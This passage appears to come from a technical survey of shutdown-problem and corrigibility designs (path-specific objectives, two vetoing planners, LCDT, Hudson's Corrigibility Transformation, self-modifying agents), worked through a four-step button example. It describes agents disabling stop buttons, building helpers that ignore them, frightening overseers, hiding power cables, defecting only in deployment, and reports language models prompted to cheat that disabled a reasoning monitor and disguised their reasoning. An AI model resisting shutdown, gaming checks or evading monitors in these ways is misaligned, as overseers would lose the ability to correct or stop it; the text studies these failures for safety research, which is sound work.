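The agent over-invests with either the rule or the frozen value, and with the frozen value its figures match those of Holtman's agent. But in every row Disable scores 10 points less than Work, because Work scores 10 + 30q and Disable scores 30q, where q is the estimated chance of running. A poor estimate of q therefore makes this agent less useful but gives it no reason to attack the button.

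That holds only if the estimate does not depend on anything the agent's action can change. If the designer's rule forecasts presses from the number of people near the control panel, the agent could raise its score by keeping people away, which would restore the control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues also advise against deriving the estimate from the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply.

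The designer can also choose the wrong default action. If Disable were the default, the shutdown agent would assume that its button was already disabled. It would not spend a step disabling the button, but it would invest as though the button no longer worked. The ice-cream agent does worse with barging as its default. It expects the person to be in the river at the next step whatever it does now, so barging and waiting at the blocked path both appear to lead to 10 points. Depending on how it breaks the tie, it either barges or waits forever, always expecting the person to be gone at the next step.

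A default has to be something the designers would be content to see the agent do. It doesn't have to be a good way of doing the task, so it is easier to specify than a full set of values. But doing nothing isn't always a safe default. Overseers might well press the button of an idle warehouse robot nine times in ten. A robot with idleness as its default would then plan its work as if it would be interrupted that often, even though that rate applies only to idle robots.

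### Taylor's version and other forerunners

An earlier proposal did without a default action. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalised an idea of Chris Olah's, in which an agent with action A and outcome C ignores any influence that passes through a chosen variable B. Taylor's reference point for B is the agent's own choice. Let d be the agent's probability distribution over actions, and d′ any alternative to it. The value of d′ is

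v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)), and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The agent's distribution d is optimal if no other distribution d′ does better when both are evaluated on the values of B that d produces. This resembles an equilibrium in a game, and Taylor points out that a solution always exists.

In Taylor's example, B is whether anyone presses a shutdown button. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses it, and a reward for shutting down properly if somebody does.

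| Action | Is the button pressed as a result? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal here. If the agent shuts down at once, the overseers don't press the button, and given that, it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the overseers press the button, and given that, it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between the two at random. Half the time the agent makes paperclips and the overseers press the button, and half the time it shuts down although nobody has asked it to.

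Each of the two actions is worth 5 points under the altered calculation, but both actually earn nothing because the agent always does what would have suited the other state of the button. Destroying the button would actually have earned 9 points. The rule therefore protects the button but leaves the agent useless.

A fixed default action removes the randomness but not the mismatch. If the default is to shut down, the agent assumes that nobody will press, makes 10 paperclips, and provokes a press. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, it assumes a press and shuts down at once. The mismatch arises because the overseers' decision depends heavily on the agent's action. It does not arise in the four-step example, because working and investing lead to the same chance of a press.

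A reader's example in the discussion of Taylor's post shows another weakness. A fair coin lands before the agent acts, and someone will later press the button if it came up heads. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is valuable only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is valuable only if it isn't. It should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. Under Taylor's rule, it ignores the coin and always makes whichever object is worth more, because it plans with a separately drawn value of B. Such an agent would also ignore signs that its overseers were about to stop it, even though it could use them to limit the damage.

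Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids this defect because it keeps the chance factors ε the same in the real and imagined courses of events. If the coin came up heads, the button would be pressed under the default action too, so the agent makes a paperclip. To keep this advantage, a designer has to forecast the delicate state from the present situation. If the designer instead fixed the button's value at "not pressed", the agent would make staples even after heads.

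*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, another response to Taylor, suggests making B artificially independent of the agent's action. This requires a background distribution over actions to determine how likely each value of B is, so the designer again has to decide what the agent would have done by default.

Farquhar and colleagues reinterpret several proposals, including Taylor's, as path-specific objectives. Most of these proposals began as remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever computes its reward.

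| Earlier proposal | What it treats as delicate | How it sets the course |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | The agent's own policy, with a separate sample |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | A default policy |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | The process of learning the reward function | What would have happened if the agent had not acted |
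| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | Their present value |
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function | Its present value |
| Swapping agents between environments | The distribution of states | A fixed pool of other environments |

Holtman notes that his input-terminal agent from the previous section resembles the two frozen designs, because in each case the arrow into the reward starts from something in the past, which the agent can't change. *MONA* (2025) presents a method for training agents that look only one step ahead, and uses the path rule to prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states.

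Putting these proposals in one framework also reveals a shared assumption. According to Farquhar and colleagues, they are safe only if the delicate state can withstand unintended influence, a condition not acknowledged in any of the proposals.

### What experiments cannot supply

Over a single step, experiments can provide the numbers for a path-specific score. Over several steps they generally can't, even with unlimited data.

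Suppose the post a website shows in the morning affects whether a user visits at noon. A noon visit puts the user on a mailing list and gives them a taste for quizzes. In the evening, the site sends a quiz to everyone on the list, and those with a taste for quizzes click on it. The designers treat taste as delicate but allow the morning post to influence clicks through the mailing list. To score a new morning post, they need to know how many users would click if the mailing list were as it would be after the new post, but users' tastes were as they would be after the default post.

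Suppose an experiment shows each user one of the two posts at random, and in both groups half of the users visit at noon and half click in the evening. The same people might visit whichever post they saw, because they are free at noon, in which case the path-specific score for the new post is 1/2. Or each post might attract exactly the users the other puts off. Then everyone on the new post's mailing list would have stayed away after the default post and acquired no taste for quizzes, so the score is zero. No experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody can show the same user both posts on the same morning.

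The noon visit causes the problem because it affects the reward along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl published a theorem in 2005 showing that variables of this kind are the obstacle. In any delicate task with several steps, the ordinary state after the first action is such a variable. Designers can avoid the problem in a simulator by rerunning the same simulated morning with the same random numbers and changing only the post. Outside a simulator, they need further assumptions about how the two outcomes are related. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that milder assumptions could at least bound the score in some cases.

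They also point out that all three of their ways to approximate the score remove the control incentive even when they are inaccurate, because the proof requires only that the estimate of Z doesn't depend on the action. But the proof assumes that the agent's model attributes the right effects to Z, and *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a model learned from data can misattribute them.

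Their example is a mobile game that profits when newcomers buy expensive weapons. If the game matches a newcomer against a stronger player with a flashy mace, the newcomer loses, credits the mace, and buys one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. To stop this manipulation, the designers treat the newcomer's ranking of the weapons as delicate and freeze it at its original value, where the two are equal. But the newcomer also learns something about fighting with a mace by losing to one. The score therefore depends on what a player would buy after gaining some skill with the mace but still ranking it no higher than the sword, and the data may include no such player.

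One model that fits the data perfectly attributes purchases to the ranking. It predicts that this imaginary player will buy the cheaper sword, so the game gains nothing from the mismatch. Another model fits just as well but attributes purchases to skill. It predicts that the player will buy the mace, so the game keeps matching newcomers against maces. The designers have removed the control incentive on the ranking, but skill now serves as a proxy for it. Some players may have the missing combination, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how it performs, but the game would then base its treatment of every newcomer on those few players.

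Armstrong and Gorman were criticising a proposal in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) to reward a social media system for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that removing the incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can stand in for it, and that the click predictions must not already contain the effect of changed opinions. One of their suggestions is to train the predictor on users who have each seen a single post. Holtman replies that this would work but would severely limit the training data, and that it is hard to model a person's original opinions from their clicks.

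He also suggests treating knowledge of the game as delicate, along with the ranking. This closes the gap in the example, but other proxies may remain, and each variable the designers add makes the agent less able to do the job. If they added enough of them, he says, it would be simpler to pick the opponents with a random number generator.

### The recommender simulation

Holtman gives a small example of what freezing a user's opinions achieves when the predictions are right. A website suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Users click on a post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring an average of 0.97 clicks and five panda posts bring 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows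 pandas. If the user's opinion of pandas is frozen, the calculation gives every panda post a 0.4 chance of a click. The average for five panda posts is then only 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a larger simulation, designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, small neural networks recommended articles to a sample of users and earned a point for every click. Users who clicked came back more often, and users grew more interested in whatever type of article they were shown. Every 10 steps, the best-performing networks across 20 environments replaced the worst. This favors networks whose users have become easy to predict, even if no single recommendation is chosen for that purpose.

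The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the service could influence, reasoning that a service may try to win people back by serving them well but should not try to change what they like. They then ranked the networks by a path-specific score, estimated in each of the three ways. The default policy made random recommendations. Under the rule, each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly stronger at every step. The frozen version kept preferences at their starting values.

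Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate as under ordinary training, and the extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

The earlier remedy of moving networks to a different environment at every step did worse in the end. It slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less, but it also regularised the networks, which made them more accurate and eventually led to more drift.

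None of the methods stopped users' preferences from drifting. Preferences moved even when the articles were chosen at random, because these users come to like whatever they see. Preferences also moved faster when a user saw the same topic repeatedly, which is what an accurate recommender will show them. A network with no incentive to change users' tastes therefore still changes them by recommending accurately.

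### Safe only if accidents are harmless

A delicate state is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They also borrow a distinction from computing between protection against accidents and protection against intruders. Making someone type out a full command before it deletes their files provides only the first. A path-specific objective suits systems that are already protected against accidental harm but not against deliberate manipulation.

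The simulated users fail this test, and it is easy to describe real ones who would too. Suppose the articles that a person finds most interesting, given their current beliefs, would also radicalise them. A recommender that treats those beliefs as fixed will show them those articles, even if its objective doesn't reward radicalising them.

The ice-cream agent could fail in the same way if it had a fourth option, a cart that earns 1.1 points by covering the long path a little faster but is so wide that it always sweeps the person into the river. Because the agent's score holds the person's position fixed, taking the cart would gain it 0.1 points, so it would take the cart every time.

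Everitt and his co-authors agreed with Armstrong and Gorman that control incentives leave out side effects like these, and changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because an agent can learn to behave just as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The person affected would find it hard to tell such a side effect from deliberate manipulation.

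An alternative is to penalise changes to the delicate state. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes this approach, known as an impact measure, from a path-specific objective: an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, whereas one with a path-specific objective doesn't try to cause it. A penalty would discourage the cart and slow the recommender's drift. But it also makes the score depend on the delicate state again, so by the path rule the agent regains a control incentive, this time to keep people's tastes close to the designers' baseline, even if that baseline is wrong.

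Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it. Proving stability is much harder because, by definition, some possible actions do harm a manipulable state. Designers can show at most that the agent is unlikely to take those actions by chance. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for parts of a system that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many directions, such as political preferences. The assumption looks less secure for political preferences than for reward code. People resist competing campaigns partly because the campaigns pull in different directions, and one accurate recommender used by millions might push all its users the same way as a side effect.

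## Removing influence on the button, on other agents and on updates

A path-specific agent keeps the real odds of being stopped in its calculation and ignores only its own influence on them. Other designs remove that influence differently. One fixes the button's position in the agent's plans, another removes the agent's influence on every other agent's decisions, and another rewards the agent as if it had refused every change to its goal.

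### Two planners that must agree

An agent that plans under do(Press = no) leaves its button alone, but nothing stops it from building helpers that ignore the button. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) addresses this by adding a second planner that assumes the button is pressed. The go planner maximises E[U_N | do(Press = no)] and the stop planner maximises E[U_S | do(Press = yes)], where U_N is the normal utility and U_S rewards stopping properly. Either planner can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

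The planners can also make binding agreements. The go planner plans as though the overseers will not press the button, so it gives up nothing by promising the stop planner full control if they do. The stop planner plans as though they will press it, so it can promise the go planner full control if they don't.

In the four-step example, suppose the stop planner scores 10 if everything stops after a press and 0 if anything keeps running. Suppose also that the agent can spend step 1 building a helper.

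| Action at step 1 | Go planner | Stop planner |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 30 | 10 |
| Work | 40 | 10 |
| Disable | 30 | 10 |
| Invest | 45 | 10 |
| Build a helper with no button | 60 | 0 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 55 | 10 |

The stop planner vetoes the helper that has no button because doing nothing would be better. If the go planner has most of the bargaining power, the agent builds the obedient helper and gives up 5 points to keep shutdown intact. An agent with only a balancing term would have taken the 60 points.

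The stop planner doesn't protect the button. It plans as if a press will happen even if the button is gone, so it doesn't count disabling the button against a plan, as the discussion of the proposal confirms. The agent leaves the button alone only because the go planner gains nothing by disabling it. Both planners would accept a plan that earns one extra point and destroys the button as a side effect.

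The agent has a reason to protect the wire from the button to its computer. Each planner assumes that the button will end up in its favour, so a false reading can only hurt it. But neither planner has a reason to keep the button within people's reach, and the agent might even lock it in a vault to protect the reading.

The veto can also block useful actions. If the stop planner estimates that an idle robot is even slightly easier to stop than a busy one, it will veto everything except doing nothing. One commenter also expects it to veto long-term investments. Suppose the default is to work, and the stop planner counts the points earned before a press. It then values working at 10 and investing at 0, so it vetoes investing. This veto is right if the probability of a press is 1/2, but wrong if it is 1/100 and investing is worth 44.55 points on average, against 39.7 for working. The reply is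 that the stop planner's utility need not count these points. But then the agent invests however likely a press is, because neither planner uses the real probability.

Such an agent plans as if the button's position didn't depend on whether anyone presses it, so an outsider who knows the real odds can also win bets against it. Wentworth and Lorell might add a third planner that uses the unaltered model and only tries to make money on the agent's internal bets. They don't know whether this would bring back a reason to influence the button.

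The proposal uses one planner for each time at which overseers might press the button. This becomes less practical as instructions become more detailed, because every combination of instructions needs its own planner with a veto. Ten yes-or-no instructions would need 1,024 planners. If each planner independently had a 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the chance that none of them vetoed it would be about 3 in 100,000.

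### Fixing what people want

*Stop button: towards a causal solution* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, intervenes one step earlier, on whether a person tries to press the button. Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and the AI then shuts down, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the AI's original utility. The AI's score combines B_s, the value of B if a person tries to press the button, with V_f, the value of V if nobody tries.

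Both terms always count, whatever people actually want. Suppose a successful stop is worth 100 points in the running example and we add the two terms.

| Action at step 1 | Would a person's attempt stop the agent? | Points if nobody tries | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Yes | 40 | 140 |
| Disable | No | 30 | 30 |
| Invest | Yes | 45 | 145 |
| Work, then press the button itself | Yes | 10 | 110 |

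The agent still over-invests, since V_f assumes that nobody tries to stop it. But it now loses 100 points if it disables the button or lets the button decay. If a loose wire made the button fail one time in ten, the agent would give up as much as 10 points to fix the wire. Wentworth and Lorell's agent would give up no points to keep the button within people's reach.

A strong maximiser may take this too far. Tailcalled expects it to watch people for any wish to stop it and then press the button for them, in case they trip on the way. It would also have a reason to keep people alive, since dead people can't try to press a button, though it might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Tailcalled acknowledges that the design is "not stable under delegation". In one scenario in the post, the AI stops when people press the button but its drones carry on and kill everyone, yet both terms of the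 score stay high.

In the comments on *Stop button*, Soares raises a different problem, which is that the agent might learn to find out which of the two cases it is in by frightening people and seeing whether they try to press the button. Suppose maintaining the button lowers the agent's score by 2 points in each of steps 2 to 4. If nobody tries to press the button, an agent that invests and always maintains it gets 39 points. If the agent first frightens people, which loses it 1 point, and then maintains the button only if they react, it gets 44. It still stops when people want it to, so frightening them raises its combined score by 5. Tailcalled's training method makes this test less reliable because people in the simulated runs sometimes begin to want a shutdown only later in the run.

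Soares's deeper objection is that outside training, people's wish to stop the agent may always depend on its behaviour. In every training scenario, something outside the agent fixes whether people want to stop it, whereas in the real world they want to stop it because of what they have seen it do. An agent that notices this difference may conclude that neither case from training applies, in which case its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do.

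Tailcalled replies that setting a wish to the value it already has changes nothing. If people already want to press the button, B_s is whether they would succeed. This reply is good for an agent that calculates both terms from a causal model, because an intervention on a wish is well defined whatever caused the wish. It is weaker for a trained network that has learned only from worlds where frightening people never changed what they wanted. A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the idea beyond a single button by rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, rather than for outcomes.

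### Cutting the agent off from other decisions

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger wrote *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) to prevent deception in general, rather than to protect an off switch. Causal decision theory, or CDT, tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. The L stands for "lonely", because an LCDT agent chooses as if it couldn't influence anyone, including its own future self. The rule has four steps:

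1. In a causal model of the situation, mark every decision that another agent will make or that this agent will make later.
2. On every path from the present decision to a marked one, cut the last arrow.
3. Give each marked decision the probabilities it would have under a fixed prior over the present action.
4. Choose the action that scores best in the resulting model.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate the purpose of LCDT with an agent that faces a series of choices, first in training and then in deployment, and can't tell which stage it is in. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and an overseer removes it. If it defects in deployment, it gets 4 points. With one choice at each stage, an agent that always defects gets 1 point, while one that defects half of the time averages 1.5. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a reason to hold back sometimes. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing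 it does will affect the overseer, so it sees no benefit in holding back and always defects. This is intended, because developers will see the bad behaviour in training and can correct it.

Holtman classes LCDT as a kind of counterfactual planning. In the comments, he restated the rule in terms of causal diagrams. Cutting the arrows removes the agent's control incentive on the marked decisions, as deleting a path does in his own designs.

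Holtman also points out that the rule leaves several choices to the designer, such as how to find the decisions in a learned model, where a single node might represent both the people in a factory and its conveyor belts. The choice of prior matters too. If a goalkeeper has learned from past games that a robot usually kicks to the left, and the prior reflects this, the robot can plan to kick right and exploit the goalkeeper's expectation. He would therefore use a random prior for the robot's kicks.

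LCDT removes any reason for the agent to talk its overseers out of pressing the off switch, because their decision is one of the marked ones. It doesn't remove the reason to disable the switch, because that changes only what pressing it does, not anyone's decision to press it. One commenter gives the example of an LCDT agent that secretly swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that a person's choice stays the same but has the opposite effect.

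Whether an LCDT agent disables its button in the running example depends on how the button works. If pressing it cuts the power to the motors, disabling it affects the score without going through the agent's later decisions, so LCDT leaves that path in place. If pressing it sends a signal that the agent obeys by choosing to stop, the path runs through those decisions, and LCDT cuts it. Let q be the fixed probability that the agent works at steps 2 to 4. Working is then worth 10 + 30q, disabling 30q and investing 45q.

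| How the model treats steps 2 to 4 | Work | Disable | Invest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button cuts the power, or the later steps are part of the present plan | 25 | 30 | 22.5 | Disable |
| Separate decisions, with q = 1/2 | 25 | 15 | 22.5 | Work |
| Separate decisions, with q = 1 | 40 | 30 | 45 | Invest |
| Separate decisions, with q = 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Work |

When the later steps count as separate decisions, disabling the button is always worth 10 points less than working. With q = 1/2, the figures match those of the path-specific agent. If the later steps don't count as separate decisions, or if the button bypasses them, the agent is no safer than a factual planner.

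The value of q is a separate problem because it determines how far ahead the agent plans. A commenter notes that an agent that expects never to act again won't start a paperclip factory, while one that expects its later selves to continue the work will. But the first agent also won't gather information or think a problem through, since those take several steps too. Shimi and Hubinger don't say where the prior should come from.

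Another objection is that almost any effect on the world changes what other people can do. Joe Collman argues that an agent that can't influence anyone's options can't coherently expect to influence anything. Hubinger accepts that the model is inconsistent when the agent makes a decision, and asks what harm the inconsistency would do. Collman suggests that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output anyway. More generally, it would accept a terrible effect on other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

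Hubinger replies that LCDT is meant only to keep an agent from being deceptive, not to make it good, and that an agent that is going to delete itself will do so in training, where people can see and correct it. Relying on training to correct other faults is reasonable when training can reveal them. It is less reassuring for an off switch, because an agent may never have had the chance to disable a real one during training.

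The rule also makes the agent much less useful. It can't ask someone to open a door, because it thinks its request will make no difference. If a person hands out its rewards, it is indifferent between all its actions. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using it for imitation, which doesn't require influencing anyone. It would imitate an idealised adviser, a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. But Collman points out that an efficient simulation of people probably contains parts that are themselves agents, and an LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment to those parts. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

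All of these results assume that the model labels agents correctly. If it represents a person as a mass of neurons, with no single part marked as an agent, LCDT has no link to cut. The LCDT agent could then look for inputs to those neurons that produce the behaviour it wants.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) begins by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty, an ability that most safety designs try to remove. An update is any change to the agent's goal, including a shutdown. Developers send updates through designated channels, such as an official stop button. Each action combines a base action *a*, such as working or investing, with a choice to refuse (0) or accept (1) updates.

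An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on preventing updates. It won't give up 10 points to disable its button, because it can ignore the button instead. Hudson then removes the reason to refuse by changing the reward to

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ × [i = 1]

Here Q_G(s, a_0) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal G if it took base action a in state s, refused any update, and kept pursuing G. The last term adds a small bonus δ for accepting an update. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and doesn't count any later rewards.

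With a bonus of 1 point, the running example looks like this:

| Base action at step 1 | Predicted total if the agent refuses | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Disable | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Invest | 45 | 45 | 46 |

The agent invests and accepts the update. The bonus can be small because the predicted total is the same in both columns, so even a badly wrong prediction doesn't make refusing more attractive. A flat reward for being shut down would have to be set much more carefully.

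The main theorem covers "basic" goals, which assign no value to which goal the agent has. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through designated channels. The transformed goal meets this definition almost by construction, since its reward is already calculated as if the agent refuses the update. Hudson also proves that the transformed goal is interruptible, meaning that the agent has no reason to prevent people from stopping an action halfway through, because it has already received its reward by then.

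The theorem also guarantees that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, but only up to the first update. This part assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whatever goal the agent has. People may break this assumption by treating corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects people to be more cooperative with them. Performance after an update isn't counted, so the theorem allows over-investment. In the example, the agent invests and gets a true average of 22.5 points, when working would have given it 25.

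Hudson admits that the agent has no strict reason to avoid disabling the button when doing so has no downside, so developers must make sure that tampering always has one. Tampering can still benefit the agent through a side effect. If cutting through the button's cable shortened the agent's route and raised its predicted total by one point, the agent would cut the cable.

The protection also covers only the designated channels. Suppose people would probably respond to a refusal by pulling out the power cable. The predicted totals reflect this, so the agent has the same reason as Holtman's stop-button agent to lock the cable away. It has this reason even though it would really have accepted the update, because its reward comes from a prediction in which it refuses.

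### An agent that knows it exists

Some earlier designs work only if the agent's model leaves out the agent itself or the shutdown signals. According to Hudson, this applies to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), and Holtman's design with a balancing term has a similar limitation. The guarantees of these designs would not cover an agent that understood that its goal was stored in a computer and that people could change it.

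In Hudson's mathematics, every state of the world includes the agent's current goal, so the agent may know where its goal is stored, what could change it, and how its own actions affect this. The method still works because it requires only an accurate prediction of what would happen if the agent refused, which the agent really could do. The agent doesn't have to plan in an altered model.

While training gradually teaches Hudson's agent to accept updates, the agent can still refuse some and learn from the results. When nobody sends an update, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so either choice provides data about both. This makes its predictions about updates easier to learn than the predictions in Holtman's planning worlds, which concern situations missing from the real record.

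The drawback is that the agent must actually be able to refuse, at least in training. If training fails and the agent learns its original goal instead of the transformed one, it will have both a reason to refuse its overseers and an easy way to do it. Hudson thinks this is unlikely to happen by default, because an agent needs some training signal to learn to care about the long term. The theorems don't establish this claim about how networks learn.

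### New agents and changed goals

The basic transformation doesn't stop an agent from building helpers that ignore the button. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, so a helper that accepts updates is no less valuable to it than an equally capable one that resists them. The extension also adds to the original goal a penalty for creating any agent that resists updates or might create others that do. The penalty must be larger than the difference between the best and worst totals the agent could predict.

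We can use the two helpers from the earlier example. If the agent refuses all updates, building a helper with no button leads to 60 points and building an obedient one leads to 55. The worst option is worth 30, which is 30 less than the helper with no button, so the penalty has to be more than 30. With a penalty of 31, the helper with no button is worth 29 points, so the agent builds the obedient one.

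Hudson proves that under the extended goal each agent passes the property on to the next, and that performance before the first update is no worse than under the penalised goal. But the proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions create agents that resist updates. Hudson says that a full definition of these actions is beyond the paper's scope and suggests, for the near future, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would leave out hiring an outside contractor or writing ordinary software to continue the agent's work.

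Another theorem concerns agents that change their own goals to get an easy reward. An agent that has learned to value the reward number itself, rather than the behaviour the reward is supposed to encourage, might want to rewrite its goal so that every action earns a huge reward. Under the transformation, it gains nothing from this, because it receives the reward for rewriting its goal before the rewrite takes effect, and it doesn't count later rewards. The theorem doesn't apply if training has produced an agent that does care about later rewards.

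A network rewarded for accurate predictions may also steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests having two predictors compete, so that neither benefits from the choice of action.

### What the experiments found

In Hudson's first experiment, small neural networks had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Two tiles on the way would each shut the agent down 90% of the time unless it had first pushed a button to disable that tile. One tile represented a designated shutdown channel, which the agent could also refuse, and the other represented an undesignated one. The agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

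Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated tile was. That is close to the maximum, since the tile sends a signal only 90% of the time. Agents with standard training accepted in less than 8% of tests, and a large reward for accepting raised this only to about 9%. When the experimenters removed the agents' ability to refuse, the agents instead disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of tests when both tiles were active and in 80% when it was the only one. This is good evidence that agents that can't refuse shutdown may resist it in another way, at least in a small world where an alternative is easy.

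The transformation had a smaller advantage in the second experiment. Agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit in future. Agents with standard training accepted about 5% of these updates. In the environment with the most fruit, the transformed goal raised this to 98%, and a large reward for accepting updates raised it to 96%. Where fruit was scarce, acceptance was 95% with the transformed goal and 74% with the large reward. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid picking fruit under supervision.

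Hudson then tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating.

| Average of the three models | Original goal | Original goal, with the option to disable the monitor | Transformed goal, with the same option |
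|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated successfully | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Under the original goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, while GPT-OSS-120B often refused and disabled it on only a third of the problems. Almost all the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5.

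These results are weak evidence about whether models can learn the transformed goal. The prompt expressed that goal by instructing the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. A model could leave the monitor on just by following instructions, and the experiment had no comparison prompt that kept the original goal and only forbade disabling the monitor. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative, because the part of the prompt that suggested disguise stayed the same. The theory predicts this drop, since a model that behaves as if the monitor will be off has no reason to hide anything from it.

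## Testing the designs when the agent can rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own program, or write the next version of itself, could escape its overseers without disabling a button or a monitor. It could replace its rule for choosing actions with a more dangerous one, or keep the rule and remove the stop check, the code that makes it halt when someone presses the button. A design can prevent either change and still allow the other.

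### How each agent rates the other rules

Suppose the agent can install any of the main designs' rules just before step 1 of the four-step example. Under the factual planner's rule, it would then disable the button. Under the rule of a false-belief agent or a counterfactual planner, it would invest. Under a path-specific rule with Work as the default, it would work. The agent rates each rule by scoring the action that rule would lead to.

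| Agent doing the rating | Factual rule (Disable) | False-belief or counterfactual rule (Invest) | Path-specific rule (Work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | 30 | 22.5 | 25 |
| False-belief agent | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Counterfactual planner | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Path-specific agent | 15 | 22.5 | 25 |

Every agent rates its own rule highest. The false-belief agent and the counterfactual planner both reject the factual rule because following it would waste a step on a button that, by their calculation, makes no difference. Neither has a reason to become a factual planner, even if it understands exactly how it differs from one.

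This is close to automatic, since an agent that already picks the highest-scoring action can't find a rule that picks a higher-scoring one. But it holds only while the agent keeps scoring actions the same way. The false-belief agent is a factual planner with one wrong input, so once evidence corrects the belief, its scores become those in the first row. The counterfactual planner's scores don't change when it learns about the button.

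Self-improvement probably makes an agent lose a false belief sooner. Suppose someone offers both agents a better learning program that draws more from the same records. The false-belief agent accepts, because better predictions usually mean more points and it expects them to confirm its belief that the button is dead. If the designer wrote the falsehood into its world model as a fixed rule, the agent may have a reason to rewrite that rule, because the rule makes it predict its own stoppages badly. The counterfactual planner also accepts the new program, but a better predictor doesn't restore the arrow missing from its planning world.

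Holtman considers a related worry, that a clever agent might learn how it makes its own choices and break down in confusion. It could learn this from its record of what it did in each situation. However, none of his planning worlds uses a model of how the agent makes its choices, so what the agent learns about itself doesn't affect the calculation.

### When an agent keeps its goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out more generally when an agent will leave its goal unchanged. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy it will use from then on. The agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but it makes the model a hard test.

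They compare three agents, which differ in how they value the future.

| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks it | May care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
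| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then value every future at the maximum. They prove that no other policy scores higher by that agent's standard. The ignorant agent may or may not type it. The realistic agent doesn't, because it values winning now and foresees that its later self would have no reason to win.

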